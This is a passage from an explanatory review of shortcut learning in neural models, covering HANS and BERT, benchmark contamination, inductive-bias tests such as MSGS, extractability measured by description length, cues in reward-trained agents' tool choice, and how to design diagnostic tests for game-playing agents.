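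McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an outside set of comparisons between animals, such as whether "the cat is not nastier than the dog" implies "the dog is not nastier than the cat". On short items where the right answer was "non-entailment", the extra training raised BERT's score from 28% to 73%. On long ones, the score rose only from 26% to 33%. So the added examples taught BERT something that extends beyond the templates, but not a general grasp of how word order affects meaning. The HANS score alone is not enough to determine how far this kind of retraining can create a concept.

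### The same model, trained 100 times

The HANS results also depend on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, using the same pre-trained model and the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT.

The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Their scores varied much more on the diagnostic lexical overlap items in HANS, ranging from 5% to 55% with a mean of 28%. They ranged from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps.

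The original finding of 0% on the swaps therefore applied to only one trained model, and another run of the same procedure could have produced a model that got most of them right. Comparing two kinds of model by training each once can easily give the wrong answer. Still, the best of the 100 models was barely above chance on lexical overlap, and none scored higher than 14% on the diagnostic subsequence items or 24% on the constituent items.

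According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the 100 models fall into two groups, one that makes some use of grammar and one that treats a sentence more like a bag of words. The two groups occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of parameter settings where training error is low, separated by settings where it is higher. Further small adjustments would therefore be unlikely to turn a bag-of-words model into one that makes some use of grammar.

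BERT still fails HANS if researchers train it in the old way. Ravuru and Srivastava did this in 2026, seven years after HANS, and BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the diagnostic lexical overlap items. When they used a training method that discourages reliance on the surface patterns their system had discovered, the score on those items rose to 54.3%, which is about chance, and the MNLI score fell by about one point. The score on the diagnostic items also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

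### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Current language models are much larger than BERT and usually answer from instructions, without fine-tuning on MNLI. They therefore have less opportunity to learn that dataset's quirks, although they may have learned similar patterns, or the dataset itself, in pre-training.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, two sizes of OLMo 3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. They did not use HANS. They took pairs from MNLI and damaged them, for example by deleting every noun from both sentences. A person often can't tell whether one such sentence implies the other, but cues like "not" and "never" remain. To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that survives:

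R = 100 × (score on damaged items − chance) / (score on intact items − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33.3%. A model that scores 90% on intact pairs and 70% without nouns has an R of about 65.

When the nouns were removed, the seven models that answer directly kept 36 to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. They kept only 14 to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. Size made little difference, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI and the 32-billion-parameter version kept 70%.

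Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This could mean that reasoning makes a model less dependent on cues, but the evidence comes from one model tested on 400 items per dataset. The results for the other seven may not generalize to reasoning models.

Damaging the input can also bias a model towards one answer, which makes it look worse than it is. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items. By its raw score, it had kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then subtracted each answer's average score across all items before picking the highest, and the figure rose to 49%. The bias had hidden some of the model's remaining ability to tell the items apart.

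This doesn't show that the models rely on cues when they have the whole sentence, because a person who guesses "contradiction" from the word "never" in a garbled sentence can still read an intact one properly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore also tested the models on new sentence pairs, including 148 that two other language models had written under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. With these pairs intact, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%. They can evidently draw ordinary inferences without the usual cues, though the pairs were fairly easy and most had been checked by only one volunteer.

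The earlier failures on grammatical agreement have largely disappeared. BERT already did well on agreement tests, and the language models that Tang and Qu used as validators matched human judgements on the great majority of pairs from BLiMP, which covers agreement and many other points of grammar.

The influence of shared words has lasted longer. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for it in models' internal vectors for sentences. Each test used an original sentence, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. For example, the original could be "The dog chased the cat", the paraphrase "The cat was chased by the dog" and the distractor "The cat chased the dog". A model succeeds if the vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer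 to each other than either is to the distractor's.

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often failed this test, especially in their middle layers. Further training to follow instructions helped in the later layers but didn't remove the problem. Even models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning had trouble when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. They were almost perfect when it changed the name of a person or place. The difficulty with relations resembles BERT's trouble with subject-object swaps. But Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between vectors, and a model that fails by this measure may still correctly answer a question about the two sentences.

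There is some evidence that word overlap also affects language models' answers. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to do better at inference with metaphors when the premise and hypothesis shared more words. Scores were also lower for longer sentences, so overlap may not fully explain the result. A HANS-style test, which holds the overlap fixed and changes the right answer, would better separate the effects of overlap and length.

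These studies leave the central HANS question open for current models. A model that scores 95% on easy new pairs could still go wrong on a subject-object swap, because word overlap can give the right answer even on pairs without the well-known cues. It could also still fail on Ettinger's negated sentences. Success on inference in general makes a total failure like BERT's less likely, but only tests on diagnostic cases can rule it out.

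### Could the models have seen the answers?

Running HANS on a current model would not settle the matter either. The dataset, its templates and the code that generates it have been public since 2019, so a newer model could have trained on them, which could raise its score. In the experiment with added examples, a modest number of HANS-like items was enough to raise BERT's score to 100%, but it still failed completely on some types of sentence that the researchers had left out.

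Keeping HANS out of the fine-tuning data does not ensure that a model has never seen it. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 2 on MNLI and then tests it on HANS. But Llama 2 came out four years after HANS, so its pre-training data could have included the test.

BLiMP has the same problem. A model that had memorised the benchmark would accept even its wrong labels, as Tang and Qu's validators usually did. But a model that had learned similar preferences from ordinary text would accept them too.

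In one of several tests for memorisation on MNLI and ANLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. The model recovered the exact word in 43 to 70% of cases on the tasks with sentence pairs, but the hidden word usually also appeared in the other sentence, so the model could copy it rather than remember it. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23 and 35%, and it was about as high for ANLI as for MNLI.

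They also searched for the test sentences in the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. They found text from the premises of 21% of the MNLI items and over 70% of the items in the first two rounds of ANLI, which draw on Wikipedia. Only 1 to 4% of the long hypotheses turned up, so the benchmark items themselves were rare in the data. If memory had helped the models with damaged sentences, they should have done better on items whose premises were in the data, but there was no consistent difference across 80 comparisons. The search could find only exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrased or reformatted benchmark.

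The new sentence pairs give stronger evidence because the models can't have seen them. Their premises come from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. They include the 148 pairs without the usual cues and another 168 in the style of MNLI. If the models' performance on damaged MNLI items came from memory, it should have vanished on new pairs of either kind.

Without nouns, the eight models kept 50 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs and 37 to 57% on the pairs without cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then deleted everything except the nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "never". The seven models tested this way did worse on the MNLI-style pairs, keeping 42 to 59%, compared with 62 to 74% on the others. The advantage of the MNLI-style pairs disappeared along with the words that carry the cues, which is what one would expect from a shortcut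 but not from memory. The two sets also differed in other ways (for instance, the pairs without cues had longer hypotheses), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Models that run on a company's servers may still rely partly on memory for MNLI itself. When the nouns were removed, accuracy for Qwen and the two OLMo models fell less on items that a simple classifier could solve from the hypothesis alone. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed this pattern on the new pairs but not on MNLI. Their training data are secret, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't rule out that these models had memorised parts of MNLI. The models may also have used cues that the simple classifier missed, such as word overlap.

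A model can also get an item right because it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence. On the yes-or-no questions, models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance when the passages were removed. The questions contained no obvious cues and the models showed no sign of memorisation, so they most likely relied on what they knew about biomedicine. A correct answer on this test therefore does not show whether a model used the evidence.

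## How do the tests reveal which rule a learner prefers?

HANS showed that BERT relied on word overlap after training on MNLI, but not how much of this was due to MNLI and how much to BERT. Most MNLI examples with overlapping words support the shortcut, so almost any learner might have adopted it. To measure a learner's own preference, or inductive bias, researchers construct the training data as well as the test. They train the learner on examples that fit two rules equally well, then test it on examples where the rules give different answers. The training data favours neither rule, so the learner's answers show which one it prefers.

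*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) illustrates the idea with a made-up word. Suppose a learner hears that a blue triangle is a "blick", which could refer to its shape or its colour. If the learner then applies the word to red triangles but not to blue squares, it prefers rules about shape to rules about colour. Mazes in which every exit is green are ambiguous in the same way.

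An agent that heads for a green box instead of a red exit might be unable to learn the rule "go to the exit". Researchers therefore also train the learner on data that fit only one rule. If it can learn either rule when the data require it, its choice on data that fit both rules reflects a preference.

### Two rules for forming a question

An English speaker turns "Your zebra does read" into a question by moving "does" to the front. Two rules fit this example: move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules produce different questions from "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The main-clause rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

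Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions of this sort yet all learn the main-clause rule, so they must have an innate bias towards rules based on grammatical structure. McCoy, Frank and Linzen wanted to know what would give a neural network such a bias. They trained small networks either to repeat a sentence or to turn it into a question, depending on a final instruction word. In training, sentences like the one about the dancing zebras appeared only with the instruction to repeat, so the networks learned to process them without seeing the corresponding questions.

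In the test, McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, because most networks made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. The table shows how often the first word was the main clause's auxiliary. Each figure is the median across 100 networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. The rows are three designs for the unit that updates the network's memory after each word. The columns are versions of attention, a mechanism that gives the network access to its earlier states as it produces the output.

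| Unit | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the basic task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These design choices have no obvious connection to grammar, but they reversed the networks' preference. Changing the attention from location to content made the SRN more likely to follow the main-clause rule and the GRU much less likely. Part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM seems to arise because the GRU keeps the values in its memory within fixed limits. When McCoy and colleagues added such limits to the LSTM with attention by location, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Chance also affected the scores, which ranged from 17% to 90% for the SRN with attention by content. Chance had also mattered when McCoy and other colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times.

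A second task showed that the GRU's 78% did not reflect a general preference for rules based on grammatical structure. The networks had to put sentences like "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, after training on examples where the subject was also the most recent noun. All the networks in the table that had learned the task matched the verb to the most recent noun ("swim") at least 96% of the time. A result on one ambiguous task therefore shows only which of two particular rules a learner prefers, and it takes several tasks to show a more general preference.

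Only one design followed the structural rule on both tasks. It received the correct grammatical tree for each sentence and combined words in the order the tree gave. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense, but only 5% and 7% with incorrect trees. McCoy and colleagues then trained this network and an ordinary GRU on unambiguous data for each of the four rules. Both learned all four, with scores of at least 91%, so the tree network could have learned the simpler rules and the GRU could have learned the structural ones.

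McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may need grammatical structure built into its design to generalise as people do. But their networks were trained from scratch on sentences with a vocabulary of only 75 words, and a pre-trained language model might learn to generalise that way from ordinary text.

### What pre-training adds

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this with a dataset called MSGS. It pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The linguistic features include whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence contains an adjective. The surface features include whether the sentence contains "the", whether it exceeds a certain number of words, and whether it is in title case.

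In one task, every training sentence in the first category has a main verb in "-ing" and contains "the". Every training sentence in the second category has neither. In the test, the sentences with a main verb in "-ing" lack "the", and the others contain it. Warstadt and colleagues generated the test sentences from different templates so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar pattern.

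Each model's score was the Matthews correlation between its answers and the linguistic feature. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic feature, −1 that it always followed the surface feature, and 0 that it showed no preference. If a model uses both answers equally often on a balanced test, the score is twice its accuracy minus one, so following the linguistic feature 90% of the time gives 0.8.

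Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 versions of RoBERTa. They pre-trained 12 themselves, three on each of four amounts of text (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words). The thirteenth was the publicly available RoBERTa, whose pre-training data they estimate at 30 billion words. In control tasks with a single feature, most models did almost perfectly, although those pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble recognising adjectives and one grammatical construction. Warstadt and colleagues excluded any run that failed the relevant control.

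On the ambiguous tasks, the 12 smaller-scale models mostly followed the surface features. Only the public RoBERTa tended to follow the linguistic features, and even it often chose the surface feature. So pre-training on a fairly small amount of text was enough for a model to represent most of the linguistic features, but a model needed far more text to prefer them.

The models' preferences also varied with the cue. Most models ignored sentence length even when it predicted the label perfectly, but they strongly favoured capitalisation. The public RoBERTa was the only model that usually ignored the word "the".

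A model that follows the surface feature on fully ambiguous data may still be easy to correct. To measure this, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones where the surface feature gave the wrong answer. Models pre-trained on a billion words switched to the linguistic features between 0.1% and 0.3%, while those pre-trained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. Models pre-trained on a million words never switched fully. When the linguistic feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was capitalisation, the public RoBERTa needed only 10 corrective sentences in 10,000.

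The public RoBERTa's pre-training data also came from more varied sources, such as news, so comparing it with the other 12 models doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. The trend among those 12 models doesn't have this problem, since they all learned from the same mix of Wikipedia and books. *Mini Minds* (2023) tested two other small language models on 11 of the MSGS tasks, and its results are consistent with this trend. The models scored above 0.9 after training on unambiguous data and generally lower after training on ambiguous data.

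### Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

MSGS shows that models can represent a concept and still follow a cue, but it doesn't explain which cues will win. Lovering and colleagues proposed an explanation in their 2021 study of language models. Their hypothesis is that two things determine whether a fine-tuned model uses the concept:

- **Relative extractability:** how easily the model can detect the concept, compared with the cue.
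- **Evidence:** the share of training examples that contain the cue without the concept, and so show that the cue alone is not enough.

The easier the concept is to extract relative to the cue, the less evidence the model should need.

To measure extractability, Lovering and colleagues adapted a method from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). A probe's accuracy, the usual measure, doesn't show how much data the probe needed. Voita and Titov imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the model's representations of a set of sentences. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the representations, her message can be short.

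She sends the labels in S blocks. Bob can't predict anything yet, so the first block goes at full cost. Both then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after each block. The total length in bits, called the prequential or online description length, is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), summed from i = 1 to S − 1

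Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels, so the first term is the number of bits needed to send that block without any predictions. In the second term, pᵢ is the classifier trained on the first i blocks, and xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the representations and labels in the next block. A label takes no bits to send if the classifier gives it a probability of 1, one bit if the probability is 0.5, and 3.3 bits if it is 0.1. Early mistakes therefore add many bits, and a feature has a short description length if a classifier can learn it from a few examples.

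Suppose 16 yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8. The table gives invented probabilities that the classifier assigns to each correct label, and the resulting code length of each block.

| Labels sent | Cue: probability | Cue: bits | Concept: probability | Concept: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | none yet | 2.00 | none yet | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
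| 9–16 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | 3.06 | | 7.54 |

For example, the last block for the concept takes 8 × −log₂ 0.95 = 0.59 bits. Sending all 16 labels without predictions would take 16 bits. By the last block, both classifiers give every correct label a probability well above one half, so both are 100% accurate, but the concept took more than twice as many bits as the cue in total. The relative extractability of the concept is the cue's description length divided by the concept's, which is 3.06 / 7.54 = 0.41. A ratio below 1 means the cue is easier to extract.

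Voita and Titov found a case where accuracy was misleading. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech and, as a control, a tag assigned to the word at random. In the model's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones.

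Lovering and colleagues followed Voita and Titov's method, except that they trained the whole language model instead of only the probe. Their measure is therefore closer to how quickly a model learns a feature in fine-tuning than to what its original representations contain. This makes it a better predictor of fine-tuning, but also makes its success less surprising.

### Testing the hypothesis

Lovering and colleagues first used artificial data, training a small LSTM on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, and the concept was one of four patterns. At first, half the sequences contained both the concept and the cue, and the other half contained neither. The researchers then replaced between 0 and 50% of the data with cue-only sequences. The table gives the description lengths in kilobits.

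| Concept | Cue | Concept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Contains a number twice in a row | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

When the concept was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors on any type of test item once cue-only examples made up 0.1% of the data (200 sequences). When the concept was that the first and last numbers were equal, the network failed even when a large part of the training data contradicted the cue. The figures for the harder patterns are better treated as a ranking than as precise measurements. Two of the patterns took more than the 200 kilobits needed to send 200,000 labels without any predictions, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks made confident mistakes.

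In the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues trained models to judge whether English sentences were grammatical, using 20 datasets that each paired a concept with a cue. Seven datasets were about subject-verb agreement, four about words like "ever" that need a negative context, and nine about sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognised". The cues included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words. Each training set had 2,000 sentences, so a cue-only share of 0.1% meant two sentences.

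For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest cue-only share at which the model became almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99). They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this share and relative extractability, which compares how the two measures rank the datasets. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. They repeated the calculation with a second measure of extractability, based on how fast a classifier's error falls during training.

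| Model | Description length | Alternative measure |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.02 |

For the four pre-trained language models, the correlations are in the predicted direction on both measures. The fifth model, an LSTM, starts only with pre-trained vectors for single words, and its result depends on the measure. It learned the concept in isolation for only 11 of the 20 datasets, so there was little reason to expect it to prefer the concept when a cue was available. Lovering and colleagues also measured the correlation between relative extractability and the average test score, which should be positive. It was between 0.57 and 0.83 for the pre-trained models but only 0.14 for the LSTM.

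When the concept was easier to extract than the cue, models often learned the right rule even from fully ambiguous data, which had no cue-only examples. So a perfect correlation between a cue and the label is not enough to produce a shortcut.

The 20 datasets cover only three areas of grammar and reuse the same few cues, so they are not 20 independent tests. The English tests also had no concept-only sentences, so they couldn't detect a rule that was too narrow.

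Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Hermann and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, from experiments in which they controlled the features directly. They generated data with two features, one that predicted the label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut, and made the shortcut more prominent by scaling it up in the input. Networks with at least one nonlinear layer could rely on the shortcut more than an ideal classifier would. Deeper networks relied on it more, while linear models were close to the ideal. In a version with images, the features were the colours of a circle and a square, and a standard image classifier favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. These experiments changed the input rather than what a model had learned in pre-training, so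 they support the causal claim but don't directly test it for language models.

### Why probes and challenge sets disagreed

These results help explain a puzzle about BERT. Lovering and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. Yet the BERT model in the original HANS study got none of the subject-object swaps right, though they required exactly this information.

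If extractability is a matter of degree, both findings can be true. A probe is trained to find a single feature. In fine-tuning, the same feature competes with word overlap, which is probably much easier to extract and gives the right answer for about 90% of the MNLI examples in which it occurs. A model can eliminate most of its error by using overlap, which leaves little training signal for learning to use anything else.

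Lovering and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter standard for probing, under which a concept is encoded well enough if the model can access it about as easily as surface features of the text. They also warn that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a concept that was hard to extract after pre-training, even though the model can learn the concept in isolation.

This account of HANS is an extrapolation, because Lovering and colleagues didn't measure how extractable word overlap or sentence roles are on MNLI, and real datasets contain many cues at once. The account does fit the large effect of adding HANS-like examples, which gave BERT more evidence against relying on word overlap.

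### Does training by reward follow the same pattern?

The experiments so far used labelled examples. A model that learns from rewards might respond differently to cues.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2021 experiment with rewards in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a film review, had it write a continuation, and trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward was high for a positive continuation when the prompt contained the concept, and for a negative continuation when it did not. A separate model trained to recognise sentiment scored the continuations.

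In one task, the concept was the word "film" rather than "movie", and the cue was the word "A" at the start. During training, prompts began with "A film review:" (both), "Movie review:" (neither) or, in varying proportions, "A movie review:" (cue only). "Film review:" (concept only) appeared only in the test. The table lists the six tasks, with the share of cue-only prompts that GPT-2 needed in training before it earned a high reward on such prompts in the test.

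| Concept | Cue | Relative extractability | Cue-only share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film", not "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign | Hash sign before it | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign | Hash sign after it | 1.58 | None |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

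The hypothesis predicts exactly this order. The first and last rows are especially useful because they involve the same two features with their roles reversed. GPT-2 used the dash in both cases, which was right in one and a shortcut in the other.

The results on concept-only prompts were less encouraging. Adding cue-only examples also raised the reward on these prompts for the ratings task, but not for most of the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned a separate response to each type of prompt it had seen.

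In the task with the hardest concept, too high a share of cue-only examples made the reward drop sharply on prompts with both features, apparently because GPT-2 had learned to write negative continuations whatever the prompt. Earlier supervised experiments had shown a similar but much smaller effect.

The larger version of GPT-2 gave similar results, as did a second set of tasks that used toxicity instead of sentiment. But all these models are tiny by current standards, and the concepts are arbitrary markers. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature. They argue that developers would do the same, but the results therefore describe only successful training.

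### Shortcuts in the choice of tools

A shortcut can influence which tool a language-model agent picks. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, giving it a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each training run, they added one cue to all the factual questions, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. They then gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue. Search doesn't help with these problems, so if the agent searches more when the cue is present, the cue must be the cause.

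On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the agent had not trained on, the agent searched in 40.1% of cases with the web-index tag and 0.9% without it. An agent trained without the cue searched in at most 1.5% of cases. Because the agent could run a pointless search and still solve the problem, accuracy was almost the same with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so a test of final answers alone would not have revealed the shortcut.

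Yang and colleagues then weakened one of the cues, an instruction to put the final answer inside special tags. The table's first column shows what share of the training examples with the cue were paired with the search tool. The other columns show how many percentage points the cue added to the rate of searching on maths problems.

| Cue goes with search | DeepMath problems | GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|
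| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut largely disappeared somewhere between correlations of 80% and 70%. Yang and colleagues count only examples with the cue, while the earlier studies count cue-only examples as a share of all the training data, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the much lower figure for RoBERTa in MSGS. In Lovering and colleagues' design, a correlation of 80% would correspond to a cue-only share of about 11%, and 70% to about 18%.

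The threshold is uncertain because it comes from one cue, one model and a single run of only 30 training steps at each level. Another run could easily give a different threshold. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold would hold for other cues and longer training.

Not every cue produced a shortcut. When Yang and colleagues added code-related cues to the maths problems, such as the header of a programming notebook, the agent didn't become noticeably more likely to use Python on factual questions. The agent had improved a great deal on the factual questions during training but hardly at all on the maths, and they suggest that an agent must learn to use a tool well before it can associate a cue with it. When they added the code-related cues to the factual questions, the rate of searching rose by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of the cue matters too.

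The second finding resembles the effect of extractability, since the model may already have learned to connect a tag about web indexes with searching, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure this. The evidence about competence is also thin, because it compares one tool the agent learned to use with one it didn't, and search and Python differ in other ways.

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the reward. The agent earned one point for a correct answer and lost half a point for each tool use that a second language model judged unnecessary. The cue then raised the rate of searching on maths problems by at most 0.3 percentage points, with no general loss of accuracy. But the agent had almost stopped searching on these problems. It may have learned to judge when a search is necessary, or never to search when the question is about maths. A maths problem that can't be solved without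 looking something up would distinguish the two.

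## What has to change when the subject is an agent that plays a game?

When a language model labels a pair of sentences, it picks one of two or three answers and the test item is over. A game-playing agent chooses among dozens of moves, several of which may be equally good, and then its opponent replies. If a test doesn't allow for this, an agent that uses the concept can fail by choosing a different, equally good move, and an agent can pass without the concept because its opponent never attacks.

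### Positions with one right move

AlphaZero's reward depends only on who wins, not on how quickly. Lovering and colleagues found that their Hex agent often wins more slowly than it could. In one position, Black could complete its chain at once, but the search usually selected a move that won a turn later. In another, where Black was certain to win, the agent used more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games it played out against itself. A test that accepted only the quickest win would fail this agent for slowness that its training did not penalize.

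An agent that can win in several ways may not use a concept immediately, so the remedy is to test it in a forced position, where every move except the right one loses. Lovering and colleagues do this by giving the opponent a nearly complete chain. When they left this chain out, the agent passed the test less often. They attribute this to the agent taking longer routes to victory.

Forcing also adds a cue, because the opponent is about to win in every test. The agent could pass by following the rule "stop the opponent's chain". Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the agent would still need the concept to find the move that stops it.

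Some situations can't be set up so that only one move is reasonable. The designer can then discard the situation or accept any of several reasonable moves, which makes it easier for the agent to pass by luck.

The test also has to script the opponent's moves. A bridge matters only if the opponent attacks it, and an opponent that chooses its own moves may play elsewhere. Each Hex test therefore specifies in advance the opponent's moves and the replies the agent should make.

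### Positions that would never come up

An illegal position is simply a mistake in the test. In Hex the players take turns, so a designer who adds three black pieces to build a pattern has to add white ones too, and a short program can check the count. But a legal position may also be one that the agent would never meet in its own games. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of state:

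- **On-policy:** the agent reaches the state by following its own policy.
- **Off-policy:** the agent doesn't reach the state, but would if it followed some other policy.
- **Unreachable:** no policy leads to the state from the start of the game, although the state is valid under the game's rules.

In one of their examples, every move takes the agent one column to the right on a grid, so it can never visit the top left corner. If a tester places the agent in that corner, it can still get to the goal.

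A tester can produce off-policy states by making the agent play a few random moves, or by starting it in the middle of a game played by a person or another agent. Producing unreachable states requires a version of the game that the tester can edit.

A concept applies in any position where it occurs, so legal but unreachable positions can fairly test whether an agent uses it. But the agent may fail on these positions just because they are unfamiliar as a whole. The control cases should therefore be as unfamiliar as the diagnostic ones.

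The agent must also have some way to succeed in each test, which is harder to ensure when software generates the tests. *Gimitest* (2026) presents a tool for testing trained policies, and one approach it describes is to search for starting situations in which the agent fails. Such a search can easily find situations that no agent could survive.

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a trained agent's losses were avoidable in simplified versions of four Atari games. They collected situations in which the agent lost within ten steps, then ran other strong agents from the same situations. They could confirm only about 40 to 90% of the situations as survivable, depending on the game and how the situations were generated. They suspect that many of the rest were impossible to survive, in which case the original agent's failures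 there reveal nothing about it.

Their remedy is to keep a situation only if at least one agent survives it, and to prefer those that most agents fail. Developers can then reuse the tests on new agents. However, failing these situations doesn't show which concept an agent lacks, and identifying it would still require matched cases.

### What counts as a pass

Suppose it is the agent's turn in Hex, with 40 open cells and one right reply. A random player picks that reply 1/40 = 2.5% of the time, whereas guessing on HANS scores 50%. If the test also requires a second reply, 38 cells will be open by then, because the agent and its opponent will each have filled one. A random player makes both replies about 0.07% of the time (1/40 × 1/38).

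| Scoring rule | Random player passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays the right move | 2.5% | The move may be right for another reason |
| The agent plays two right moves in succession | 0.07% | One slip fails the whole test |
| The agent rates the right move well above the average move | About 16% | The agent may still play another move |
| The agent wins the game | Depends on the opponent | Moves unrelated to the concept may decide the result |

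Lovering and colleagues use a third rule alongside the first two. They count a success if the agent's raw score for the right move is more than one standard deviation above the mean score for all the moves. This can detect partial learning before the agent starts to play the move. But if the scores follow a bell curve, about six of the 40 moves will be above this threshold, so a success is much weaker evidence than the agent choosing the right move.

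Longer sequences almost eliminate lucky passes, but competent agents also fail them more often. An agent that finds each right reply 90% of the time, independently of the others, will pass 81% of two-move tests but only 59% of five-move tests. The score for each move is therefore worth reporting along with the score for the whole sequence.

A random player is also too weak a baseline. When the opponent plays in a bridge, the right reply is always next to the opponent's new piece. That piece has at most six neighbouring cells, and the ends of the bridge occupy two of them, so at most four are empty. An agent with no concept of a bridge will therefore find the right reply at least 25% of the time if it plays in a random empty cell next to the opponent's last piece.

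Final reward has a more general problem. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, express it in terms of identification. Let M(π) be the score of an agent with policy π, and φ(π) the property of interest, such as the strategy it uses. The score fails to identify the property if there are two agents A and B for which

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

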